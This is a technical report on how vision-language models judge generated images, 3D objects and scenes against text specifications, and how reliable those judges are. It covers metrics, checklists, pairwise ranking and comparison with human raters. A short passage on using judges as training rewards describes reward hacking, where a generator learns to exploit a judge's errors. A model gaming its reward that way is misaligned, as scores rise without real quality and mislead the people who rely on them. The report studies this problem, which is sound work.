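# Language models as judges of objects and scenes, and their reliability as a training signal

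## What it means for a language model to judge an object or a scene

Generative models produce images, 3D objects and virtual scenes from written descriptions, and robots and software agents carry out written instructions. Researchers and companies increasingly use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images or video as well as text, to check whether the results match the text. In this report, a judge is a language model in this role, together with its prompt and inputs. The specification is the written description or instruction. The item is what the judge evaluates, which may be an image, a 3D object, a scene, or a recording of an agent's attempt at a task.

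In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Human-Aligned Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation* (2024), Wu, Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-4V the specification "Clownfish peeking out from sea anemone tendrils" and rendered views of two 3D objects that competing generators had made from it. GPT-4V picked the left object for its match with the text. It picked the right object on the other four criteria, including plausibility and texture sharpness, because the fish on the left had a distorted body that blended into the tendrils. An object can match the text better and still be worse made, so a verdict means little unless the criterion is specified.

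A verdict can also be a pass or fail on a single item, or a grade. In *DB-3DME*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 3D objects from 1 to 3, once for geometry and once for adherence to the prompt. The human raters gave one object, with the prompt "SUV", a 2 for geometry and a 3 for adherence.

An object-level judgement is a verdict on one object's identity, parts, shape, colour, material or flaws. *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist of nine yes-or-no defects at this level, five of geometry, such as missing or fused parts, and four of texture. A scene-level judgement is a verdict on whether several objects are all present, in the right numbers, positions and relations, and whether they form a coherent whole.

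Specifications for scenes can be long. In *Code4Scene*, Ye, Mantri and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build scenes in the Unreal game engine from prompts with an average of 58 checkable requirements. Of the spatial requirements whose relevant objects were confirmed to be present, 19.1% were still unmet. A rendered view can also look convincing while objects in it intersect or hang in the air. To find such faults, Ye and colleagues used state checks, which a program computes from the scene's stored data, such as positions or collisions, without using a model as a judge. Most of their requirements can't be checked this way, so they used a VLM for questions such as whether a facade looks weathered.

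### Similarity scores and object detectors

Automatic checking is older than VLM judges. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of image-text similarity built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. One network turns the image into a vector v of 512 numbers, and another turns the text into a vector c of the same length. Training pushes the vectors of matching pairs to point the same way. The score is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. In practice the cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. One consumer graphics card could score roughly 4,000 pairs a minute. Hessel and colleagues meant the score for captions that software had written about photographs, but others later used it to grade generated images.

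A similarity score is limited because one number has to stand for everything in the text. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) attributes this weakness to "bag-of-words encodings", in which the vector reflects which words occur much better than how they fit together, so "a brown dog and a black cat" lands close to "a black dog and a brown cat". On a test of such compositional captions, *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) reports that a model answering a question about the image did five times as well as CLIPScore on basic skills like attributes and relations, and ten times as well on harder ones like counting and negation. For 3D objects, Jia and colleagues found that the similarity score correlated only weakly with people's ratings, at 0.074 for geometry and 0.228 for adherence, compared with 0.370 and 0.483 for the best off-the-shelf VLMs they tried. Part of that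 gap may come from resolution, since the input was a grid of 24 frames and CLIP-type encoders handle detailed images badly.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector to check whether an image matches its prompt. The detector draws boxes around 80 kinds of everyday object. A program counts the boxes, compares their centres to decide what is left of or above what, then cuts out each object and uses CLIP to name its colour. The image passes only if it matches every element of the prompt. Across 1,200 images, this method agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, compared with 80% for CLIPScore, and it was 22 points ahead on counting. It also gave a reason for each failure, which a similarity score like CLIPScore cannot do.

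But a detector checks only what its designers have expressed as boxes and rules. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table tends to fail because the two boxes overlap too much. Holes in an object cause errors in the colour check, and clip art causes errors in detection. These faults seemed tolerable in 2023. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 human annotations on the outputs of eight image generators and compared them with GenEval's scores. The gap between the two had widened as the pictures changed, although GenEval's method had stayed the same. It was about three points or less for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which scored 75.4% with the detector and 93.1% with people. Papers routinely report gains of two or three points on this benchmark.

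Later checks support this. *DynEval* (2026) describes GenEval's detector as often missing plainly visible objects. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that the GenEval procedure had marked as failures and judged that 190 met the requirements. This second opinion came from another model, so it is weaker evidence than the human study. Kamath and colleagues found that VLM judges can drift too. Scores from a single question about the whole prompt tended to move away from human judgement as newer generators appeared, while scores built from questions about each element were more stable.

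Human review avoids these problems and remains the usual reference, but it is slow and expensive. Zhao and colleagues ran 84 versions of a judging set-up with eight models over about a thousand 3D objects. This took 1.17 million model calls, and would be too expensive to do with human reviewers. VLMs made it possible because they accept a criterion written in ordinary words. Early developers connected an image encoder to a language model by tuning the encoder until its output fitted the language model's representations. The combined model can answer questions about style, plausibility or missing parts without a separate tool for each.

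### What people do with a verdict

Jia and colleagues name three uses for automatic evaluation: measuring the quality of generators, filtering out bad samples, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. These uses require different things from a judge.

A judge's mistakes matter least when a researcher uses it to compare systems, because the researcher averages over hundreds of items and mistakes that fall evenly on all systems largely cancel. In *4DCodeBench*, Shen, Kovačič and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild videos as 3D scenes, then had both people and a vision-language model pick the better of two reconstructions. The two resulting rankings of 17 systems had a correlation of 0.980, where 1 would mean identical order.

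Each individual verdict matters in filtering and in refinement, where the generator tries again using the judge's criticism. If the judge passes an item that does not meet the specification (a false positive), a bad item enters the collection. Failing an item that does meet it (a false negative) only wastes a good item.

The third use turns the verdict into a reward, the number that training tries to increase. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) proposes this as a next step for a judge first built for evaluation. The judged items then depend on the judge, because training moves the generator towards whatever scores well, including things that score well by mistake. Wu and colleagues warned that someone might construct patterns that GPT-4V scores highly even though they don't come from good 3D objects. Reward hacking is training that raises the judge's score while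 real quality stagnates or falls. Agreement with people on a fixed set of items is therefore good evidence that a judge can compare systems, but much weaker evidence that it will stay accurate on the outputs that training against it produces.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces several outputs for a prompt, the judge scores each one, and an update rule makes outputs with above-average scores more probable and the rest less so. Over many rounds, this raises the model's expected reward. The specification affects training only through the score, so if the judge cannot tell a four-legged chair from a three-legged one, training favors neither. Many set-ups subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the starting model, which limits how far the model can change to increase its reward. With an agent, the output is a whole sequence of actions,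 and a single verdict at the end often determines the reward for all of them.

Preference training starts with thousands of comparisons, in which a person or a judge picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Developers can fit a reward model that predicts these picks and then run reinforcement learning on its scores. Or they can adjust the generator directly, making it more likely to produce the winner and less likely to produce the loser, relative to a frozen copy of itself. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation. When the pairs come from a fixed collection, the generator still learns the mistakes in those pairs, but it cannot exploit new mistakes in the judge as it trains.

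### Measuring agreement

Suppose that people have checked 1,000 3D objects and found that 50 lack a part. Judge A is imperfect. Judge B passes everything.

| | Object is complete (950) | Object lacks a part (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 920 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Judge A fails | 30 false negatives | 30 true negatives |
| Judge B passes | 950 true positives | 50 false positives |
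| Judge B fails | 0 false negatives | 0 true negatives |

Writing TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts, the usual measures come out like this:

| Measure | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 95% | 95% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 96.8% | 100% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 40% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 97.9% | 95% |
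| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.52 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.52 | 0 |

Judge B is 95% accurate, but it gives every object the same answer, so its verdicts carry no information about the objects. Judge A is equally accurate and catches 30 of the 50 faulty objects. Precision, the share of passed objects that meet the specification, is nearly the same for both.

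Kappa separates the two judges by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Judge A passes 94% of objects and people pass 95%, so two unrelated raters with those pass rates would both pass an object 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3% of the time and both fail it 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3% of the time, for a chance agreement of 89.6%. The observed agreement of 95% is 5.4 points above chance, out of a possible 10.4, which gives a kappa of 0.52. Judge B's observed agreement is no higher than the 95% expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. The MCC is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, with each verdict coded as one or zero. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no agreement beyond chance and −1 for perfect opposition. For judge B the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

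Defects are often this rare in practice. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, 6% of objects lacked parts and 1.5% had a wrong pose or placement, so a judge that never reported a pose or placement error would be right 98.5% of the time. They therefore use the MCC as their main measure.

Precision also depends on the mix of items being judged. If judge A is given the output of a worse generator, half of whose objects lack a part, its precision drops from 98% to 71% even though its error rates are unchanged.

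Published figures often treat a reported defect, rather than a pass, as the positive. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) does this for generated videos, where the defect is solid objects passing through one another. People found a violation in 44 of 269 videos, so a model that never reported one would have been right 84% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 91% of the real violations, and 78% of its reports were correct. GPT-6 Astra reported 81%, and 92% of its reports were correct. In pass-or-fail terms, Claude passed 9% of the bad videos and GPT-6 Astra passed 19%, but Claude raised more false alarms. Claude's errors are probably preferable when filtering videos for a clean collection, though perhaps not when there are few videos to spare.

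When the judge compares two items, the simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs on which it picks the same winner as people. Guessing gives 50% if there are no ties. Shen and colleagues report 89.3% agreement for a VLM judge over 916 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.761. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two systems were in quality. They rated the systems on the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of d points normally means that the stronger side wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Agreement was near chance for systems within 50 points of each other, and reached 75% at a gap of 132 points and 90% at 343. Some of this pattern is expected with any judge, because the formula gives the better system only a 57% chance of winning at a gap of 50 points. Even so, a judge can rank a wide range of systems almost perfectly and be of little help in choosing between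 two of similar quality.

Kendall's tau applies the same idea to a ranking. It is the number of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four generators make six pairs. If the judge swaps two neighbours in people's ranking, five pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Variants of the formula adjust for ties. Hessel and colleagues used one variant to show that CLIPScore matched people's ordering of captions better than any earlier measure on one standard collection. CLIPScore scored 0.512, while the closest earlier measure scored 0.501 and needed human-written captions for comparison.

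### The human ceiling

All these measures treat people's answers as the truth, but people disagree. A judge's score therefore means little without the human ceiling, which is how well one trained person agrees with other trained people on the same items. GenEval's 83% in 2023 compares with 88% agreement between pairs of annotators, and the 89.3% of Shen and colleagues compares with 92.1% between people. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), which uses an automatic checker on written answers, treats the kappa of 0.92 between its two annotators as an upper bound. The checker reached 0.85 with one annotator and 0.84 with the other.

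Agreement between experts sets a ceiling for judges, and it can be surprisingly low. Zhao and colleagues had two professional 3D artists, who had written the defect checklist themselves, label the same 129 objects. They then scored one artist against the other as though the artist were a judge. The artist's MCC was 0.519 on geometry and 0.312 on texture. The best of 12 VLMs, all older than GPT-6, got 0.403 and 0.206 against the same labels. Its geometry score is poor compared with a perfect 1 but only moderately below the expert's, on a task where experts often disagree.

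A model that reaches the ceiling, agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other, may still make different kinds of errors than a person. Two people who agree 90% of the time may differ on scattered, unrelated items, while a model with the same agreement rate may misjudge the same kind of item every time, and a generator in training can learn to produce that kind. A good judge could also exceed the ceiling when compared with a majority vote of five people. The vote is less noisy than any one person's judgment, so the judge could match it more often than a single annotator does.

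A judge's measured reliability also depends on whose labels it is compared with. Zhao and colleagues asked trained contract annotators to label the same 129 objects as the artists. The two groups' majority verdicts matched 78.6% of the time on geometry, with a kappa of 0.44, but only 57.6% of the time on texture, with a kappa of 0.16. The artists consistently reported more defects. A judge that reproduced the artists' texture labels perfectly would therefore agree with the annotators only slightly more often than chance.

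## How a specification and an item become a verdict

Whoever builds a judge has to decide what evidence the model receives about the item, how to present the specification, what form the answer takes, and how to combine several answers into one result. The same model can pass or fail the same item depending on these choices. Suppose a generator has built a 3D scene from the specification "a kitchen with a round table, four chairs around it and a blue kettle on the stove".

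### Step 1: the evidence

Most VLMs accept only images and text, so a program first has to render the kitchen from chosen camera positions or write out its stored data as text, and either method leaves out some information.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One overview image | The room, its layout and style | A chair behind the table; the kettle, if it covers only a few pixels |
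| Close-up images | The kettle's colour and shape | The layout; whether two close-ups show the same chair |
| Depth image (distance from the camera at each pixel) | A gap between the kettle and the stove | Colour; anything behind the nearest surface |
| Normal image (the direction each surface faces) | Dents and fused parts | Colour; anything behind the nearest surface |
| Frames from a video | A robot putting the kettle on the stove | Whatever happened between the frames |
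| Text listing of scene data | Exact positions, sizes and counts | Whether the object named "kettle" looks like one |

Intersecting objects are especially hard to catch in pictures. If a chair leg runs through a table's central pedestal, the pedestal's surface hides the overlap, and the leg may seem to stand behind the pedestal. A state check would find the collision. For requirements that need a VLM, Ye and colleagues take separate close views of small or hidden objects.

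Scoring more views takes more compute, and for single objects a few views are enough. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* scored each view of a 3D object separately and averaged the results. Nine views did nearly as well as 120, and for videos four frames did nearly as well as 36. This may not carry over to rooms. Almost any view of a chair shows most of the chair, but if a specification asks for a kitchen with a kettle, the kettle might appear in only two of nine views. A judge that compares each view with the whole specification would then wrongly mark down the other seven.

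A flat image has no stored data to consult, but a judge can still get better evidence than a single look provides. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested image generators on 801 very hard prompts and found that a VLM often wrongly answers questions such as "are there eight blue caps". Their system instead draws a box around each cap, asks the VLM whether each box contains one, and has an ordinary program count the boxes. For the kitchen, it would draw boxes around the chairs. For other questions it draws lines, for instance extending a compass needle to see whether it meets the outline of the sun. If the VLM rejects a drawing, the system tries again, up to a limit.

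When the drawing keeps failing, Hu, Bell and Zheng leave that prompt out of the generator's score, which avoids an unreliable verdict. But drawing tends to fail when objects overlap heavily or don't match the prompt, and that can be the generator's fault. Leaving those prompts out may therefore make a generator look better than it is.

### Step 2: the specification

The simplest approach is to ask about the whole specification in one question: "Does this figure show 'a kitchen with a round table, four chairs around it and a blue kettle on the stove'? Please answer yes or no." The model then has to check about ten facts in a single answer, and a "no" doesn't show what is wrong.

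In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead split the text into small questions. They gave the language model GPT-3 fifteen worked examples, and it extracted the elements of each new prompt and wrote two questions for each element. For the element "four" in the kitchen prompt, these could be "Are there four chairs?", with the answer yes, and "How many chairs are there?", with a choice of numbers. A separate question-answering model then answered each question from the text alone, and the researchers discarded any question where its answer differed too much from GPT-3's. In a manual check of 1,000 of the remaining questions, only seven were unreasonable.

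A visual question-answering model then looks at the image and answers the questions. The TIFA score is the share it answers as expected:

score = (number of expected answers) / (number of questions)

Across 800 images from generators of the time, this score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The correlation depended heavily on the model that answered the questions, and was 0.49 with the weakest of the five that Hu, Liu and colleagues tried.

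Automatically written questions can bundle facts together or overlap. If the answer to "Is there a blue kettle?" is "no", the kettle could be the wrong color or missing. "Is there a kettle?" and "What is on the stove?" may both test for the same kettle, so that fact is counted twice. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023), experts checked TIFA's questions for 30 prompts and judged that 78.5% asked about a single fact and 65.4% did not duplicate another question.

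Their own method takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed sentences into simple propositions. A language model first lists the separate facts in the prompt, then turns each fact into a yes-or-no question, and finally records which questions make sense only if another has the answer yes. In the same check, 96.5% of these questions asked about a single fact and 97.5% were unique. Applied to the kitchen, the method would give roughly this list:

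| No. | Question | Ask only after a yes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this a kitchen? | – |
| 2 | Is there a table? | – |
| 3 | Is the table round? | 2 |
| 4 | Are there chairs? | – |
| 5 | Are there four chairs? | 4 |
| 6 | Are the chairs around the table? | 2 and 4 |
| 7 | Is there a stove? | – |
| 8 | Is there a kettle? | – |
| 9 | Is the kettle blue? | 8 |
| 10 | Is the kettle on the stove? | 7 and 8 |

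If the answer to question 8 is no, the judge skips questions 9 and 10 and counts both as no. This rule exists because models give contradictory answers. In one example from Cho and colleagues, a model answered that an image contained no car, and then that the car was playing soccer.

The rule raised agreement with people on individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8% for the best answering model. The rank correlation between overall scores and people's ratings barely changed (0.571 against 0.570). A missing object already lowers an image's score, and lowering it further probably doesn't often change the image's rank. The dependencies are therefore useful for finding what is wrong with a particular kitchen, but hardly matter for ranking many kitchens.

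Splitting a text can also lose part of its meaning. Suppose the specification requires four chairs around the table, but the kitchen has two at the table and two against the wall. The count is correct, and a lenient judge may accept that "the chairs" are around the table, so the kitchen can pass both questions. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* gives a similar case. From the text "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", the Davidsonian method produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which does little to tell the two people apart.

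The same work compared the approaches on Winoground, which tests models on pairs of images whose captions use the same words in a different order. One answering model matched both pairs correctly 46.0% of the time with a single question, 16.0% with TIFA's questions and 9.8% with the Davidsonian ones. Guessing gives 16.7%. The result shows that a checklist's accuracy depends on the quality of its questions, though language models from 2023 wrote the TIFA and Davidsonian questions, and current models would probably write better ones.

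### Step 3: the verdict

The plainest verdict is the word yes or no, which throws away how sure the model was. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, and a developer can read off the probability of "Yes" instead of waiting for the word. VQAScore, the measure that *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* introduced, does this with the single question about the whole text:

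VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question made from the text)

A kitchen that matches in every respect might score 0.95, and one with a teal kettle half hidden by a pan might score 0.6, though the model would answer yes to both. The probability also helps when a model says yes too readily. LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model, answered yes to 80% of the Davidsonian questions on Winoground whose correct answer was no. If such a model still gives good images a higher probability of yes than bad ones, its scores can rank the images even when it answers yes to all of them. The method only works with models that make these probabilities available.

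A judge can also grade each item, say from 1 to 10, or see two items and pick the better one. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods using the same models, and comparing pairs nearly always agreed better with people. With the open model Qwen3-VL 8B, switching from grades to comparisons raised agreement on which of two items was better from 49.1% to 60.5% for generated images, from 57.0% to 61.5% for videos, and from 58.3% to 83.7% for one collection of edited images. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, since two items often receive the same grade.

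Comparisons were also more stable than grades. Li and colleagues ran the same judge five times on the same inputs and measured how consistent its preferences were, correcting for chance as kappa does. Across four collections, consistency ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 for grading and from 0.66 to 0.86 for comparing.

The exception was a model that its developers had already fine-tuned as a reward model. It did slightly worse with pairs on the edited images, falling from 75.0% to 73.3%. In the headline comparison with larger models, an open model with 9 billion parameters reached 87.2% on those images by comparing pairs, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 reached 75.5% by grading them one at a time. Li and colleagues report no result for GPT-5 with pairs, so this is evidence for comparing pairs, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is the better judge.

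Size did matter when the method stayed the same. Li and colleagues asked versions of Qwen3-VL to choose between pairs of edited or composed images, and measured how often each picked the one that people preferred:

| Judge | Basic edits | Edits that need reasoning | Several reference images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 61.5% | 65.3% | 56.8% | 60.9% |
| 8 billion | 64.7% | 66.1% | 57.6% | 63.6% |
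| 32 billion | 68.2% | 71.5% | 63.2% | 67.6% |
| 32 billion, stored at lower precision | 68.1% | 70.8% | 66.3% | 68.0% |

Even the largest judge chose differently from people on nearly a third of the pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The difference between the two 32-billion-parameter versions is small enough to be noise.

The answers a judge is allowed to give also affect its accuracy. When Li and colleagues let the judge declare a tie, it did so in almost 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner, and its accuracy on those cases was 54.9%. Forcing a choice raised that accuracy to 83.9%. To avoid naming a winner where there is none, they ask twice, swapping the order of the images because a judge may favour one position, and record a tie if the two answers conflict.

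Even a perfectly accurate comparison can't show whether either item meets the specification. If the specification calls for a kettle and neither of two kitchens has one, the judge still picks a winner, even though both fail. Comparisons are well suited to ranking generators, but deciding whether a particular kitchen is acceptable requires judging it alone.

### From pairwise choices to a ranking

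Thousands of choices between kitchens can be turned into a rating for each generator. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every generator i a rating R_i and applies the Elo formula to the gap between two ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

If generator A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with generator B, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, and the best-fitting rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. If B also beats C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C by 9 to 1, a gap of about 382 points. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change them.

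Real results rarely fit together so neatly. A program therefore searches for the ratings that make all the observed results most probable, by maximising

L(R) = Σ W_ij × ln P(i beats j)

where W_ij is the number of times i beat j and the sum runs over every ordered pair. Li and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side.

For seven image editors, the ranking from pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ranking on LMArena, a public site where people vote between the outputs of two systems without knowing which is which. A ranking from average grades had a correlation of 0.36. These figures support pairwise choices, but less strongly than the gap suggests. With only seven systems, moving one of them a few places changes the correlation a lot. The two rankings also used different judges, and most of the grades came from earlier publications.

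On Li and colleagues' own larger set of prompts, the correlation with LMArena was 0.87 for basic edits and 0.80 for edits that need reasoning, but 0.50 for images composed from several references. They attribute the lower correlation to LMArena's simpler prompts, but it would also drop if the judge made more mistakes on hard compositions.

A stable ranking needs many verdicts. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), rankings based on 100 to 200 human judgements had an average rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.73 with the ranking based on all the judgements. With 600 to 800 judgements, the correlation reached 0.90 to 0.93. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) ranks 12 generators by each one's estimated rating minus three times that rating's uncertainty, so a new generator can't reach the top through a few lucky wins. The order was largely stable by round 250, and later changes mostly affected closely matched generators.

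Pairwise choices don't record how much better the winner is. A kitchen that wins because its kettle is a slightly better blue counts as much as one that wins because the other kitchen has no table. *WeGenBench* (2026) objects to win rates for this reason and instead ranks 16 generators by their average score per image. Averaging keeps the size of each difference, but it depends on the judge using its scale consistently, and Li and colleagues found that grading was weakest on consistency.

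### Step 4: combining the answers

A judge that works through a checklist still has to turn ten answers into one result. TIFA and the Davidsonian method take the average, while GenEval requires every element to be right. The difference is easy to see in a kitchen that has everything except the kettle:

| Rule | Result without a kettle |
|---|---|
| Average, and the judge wrongly answers yes to "is it blue?" and "is it on the stove?" | 9/10 = 0.90 |
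| Average, leaving out the questions that depend on the kettle | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Average, counting the dependent questions as no | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Every answer must be yes | Fail |

With a pass mark of 0.8, this kitchen passes under the first two rules. It fails if the dependent questions count as no, but with a longer specification, a scene could still pass without the kettle. The prompts of Ye and colleagues average 58 requirements. At that length, a scene missing only the kettle would fail three questions and still pass with 55/58, or 0.95.

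Requiring every answer to be yes has the opposite weakness, because a single mistaken "no" fails the whole item. Suppose a judge answers each question correctly 94.7% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would pass a flawless kitchen on all ten questions only 58% of the time (0.947¹⁰), and a flawless scene with 58 requirements about 4% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster on confusing images, so the true pass rates would probably be higher, but a long checklist with this rule still produces many false negatives unless the judge is very accurate. An average is much less sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer out of ten changes it by only a tenth.

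The geometric mean is a compromise between the two. It multiplies the probabilities of yes for all n questions and takes the nth root, so one very low value sharply lowers the score. If the judge gives 0.95 to the seven satisfied requirements and 0.02 to the three about the kettle, the ordinary average is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.30. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both versions of Soft-TIFA, the score that Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2. Reporting both is useful because the ordinary average measures how much of the specification the generator usually gets right, while the geometric mean measures how close it comes to getting all of it right.

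Scores for individual elements can be much higher than scores that require every element to be right. Kamath and colleagues had people check each element of GenEval 2's prompts separately. Generators did well on many individual elements, but the best one got every element right for only 35.8% of prompts. In GenOlympiad, an image that fails any easy question scores zero. Otherwise, the hard questions determine a strict score, which requires passing all of them, or a relaxed score, which gives partial credit. Google's Nano Banana Pro led the dedicated image generators with 23.9 out of 100 on the strict score and 40.0 on the relaxed one.

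The choice of rule can change which model ranks higher. Seedream 5.0 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-Image-2.5 on the strict score (15.1 against 14.9) but slightly behind on the relaxed score (28.4 against 29.6).

Strict scoring also can't make up for requirements that a method can't check. GenEval's detector recognises chairs and dining tables, but kettles aren't among its 80 kinds of object, and none of its rules checks whether a table is round. It could verify the four chairs but not most of the rest.

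### Question-based scores on current generators

Whether the older scores still follow human judgement depends mostly on which model answers the questions. The answering models of 2023 gave scores that were too high. When Cho and colleagues scored three generators, the best model's answers gave them 80% to 84%, while people's answers gave them 59% to 66%. The ranking was about the same either way. But the model got counts wrong in roughly 40% of cases, and when asked whether an image contained particular words, it almost always answered yes if the image contained any writing. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested such scores on sets of images with increasing numbers of errors. TIFA and the Davidsonian method didn't significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of mistakes that generators had made naturally.

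The same recipes do much better with newer answering models. Kamath and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to score images from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, and measured how often a correct image outscored an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. TIFA reached 91.6%, VQAScore 92.4% and Soft-TIFA 94.5%. VQAScore with the larger GPT-4o reached 91.2%, so asking about each element separately, as Soft-TIFA does, helped more than switching to GPT-4o. GenEval 2 builds its prompts from fixed templates, which makes them unusually easy to split into questions.

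In GenOlympiad, which covers generators from 2026, a VLM's answers to easy TIFA-style questions matched people's 94.7% of the time. These questions cover simple, visible facts, such as whether an image contains many dice. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raised agreement only to 95.3%, which suggests that most of the remaining errors are repeatable rather than random. For most of the hard questions, such as whether the dice add up to 131, Hu, Bell and Zheng had their system draw boxes or lines before answering.

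Relations between objects remain a weak point. *UniGenBench++* classified 168 disagreements between Google's Gemini and people and found that 53.0% concerned how elements were combined or related, while 21.4% involved borderline visual evidence. In the kitchen, a judge is therefore more likely to be wrong about whether the chairs are around the table than about whether there is a table.

More accurate answers to the questions don't fix every failure. A kitchen whose chairs have melted legs could pass all ten questions, because none of them covers how well the chairs are made. *DynEval* reports that TIFA's scores deviate substantially from human ratings, and that some popular measures, including GenEval, often give high scores to distorted images. DynEval's own measure covers image quality as well as the match with the text, so part of the disagreement is about what a score should include.

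Some developers now check one judge with another. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* gives the official GenEval 2 judge's questions to a larger model from a different developer and combines the answers in the same way. A difference between the two scores can expose mistakes that only one of the models makes, but not a requirement that the questions leave out, since both judges answer the same questions.

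## How accurately models judge single objects

A checklist made from a specification can miss defects such as melted chair legs, so researchers who test judges on single objects usually ask how well the object is made as well as how well it matches the text.

### GPT-4V as a judge of 3D objects

In an early test in 2024, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4V to compare the output of 13 text-to-3D generators. GPT-4V also wrote the test prompts, following instructions about how complex and unusual they should be. A program rendered each object from four or nine viewpoints, in colour and as normal images (which show the direction each surface faces), and placed two objects side by side. GPT-4V then explained its reasoning and answered left, right or "cannot decide" on each of five criteria. Because its answers varied from run to run, Wu and colleagues repeated each comparison with different layouts,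 numbers of views and numbers of criteria, and combined the results.

Twenty graduate students with experience in computer vision and graphics compared the same objects, three of them for each question. Wu and colleagues turned both sets of choices into Elo ratings and measured how well the two rankings matched. Thirteen generators make 78 pairs, so if there are no ties, each value of Kendall's tau corresponds to a number of pairs in the same order:

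| Criterion | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order as people's |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the text | 0.821 | 71 of 78 |
| Texture detail | 0.821 | 71 of 78 |
| Geometry detail | 0.795 | 70 of 78 |
| Plausibility (for example, no extra faces) | 0.641 | 64 of 78 |
| Whether texture and shape fit together | 0.564 | 61 of 78 |

On individual comparisons, GPT-4V's lead over older measures was smaller. For each question, Wu and colleagues took the difference between the probability that GPT-4V would pick the first object and the probability that a person would, then averaged over all questions. A perfect judge would score 0, and one that always gave 50% would score 0.5 if people were unanimous. GPT-4V's average difference was 0.307, compared with 0.400 for CLIP similarity and 0.326 for an aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive a picture is without using the prompt.

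Even on how well objects matched the text, the aesthetic score (0.318) was closer to people's choices than CLIP similarity (0.384) and not far behind GPT-4V (0.292). This is probably because the generators that made better-looking objects also followed their prompts better. A score can therefore agree with people on a criterion it doesn't measure, and that agreement could disappear with generators that make attractive objects but ignore the prompt.

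### Judges trained on 3D objects

In *Gen3DEval*, Maiti, Agapito and Kokkinos (2025) trained a model only to choose the better of two objects. It has 8.35 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4V, which is a general model. It receives four views of each object, as colour images for questions about appearance and as surface-normal images for questions about the surface. The surface-normal images expose lumps that a detailed texture might hide. The model receives the prompt only when asked how well the objects match it.

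Human comparisons of 3D objects are scarce, and Maiti and colleagues collected only about 5,000. To get more training data, they damaged copies of 140,000 artist-made objects by smoothing the surface, adding floating pieces or blurring the texture. They also altered captions so that they no longer matched the objects. These pairs don't need human labels because the original is the right answer by construction.

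| Test | Gen3DEval | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, generators used in training but new prompts | 90% | 59% |
| Appearance, new generators | 89% | 69% |
| Surface, artificial damage | 99% | 54% |
| Surface, new generators | 67% | 54% |
| Match with the text, artificial mismatches | 98% | 61% |
| Match with the text, new generators | 86% | 55% |

The figures are the share of pairs on which each model picked the right object, so guessing gives about 50%. Maiti and colleagues removed ambiguous pairs from the tests with new generators, which makes those tests easier than ordinary use. Training improved little on simpler measures for judging how well an object matches the text. With new generators, CLIP similarity got 80%, and two scores trained on people's preferences between images got 85%.

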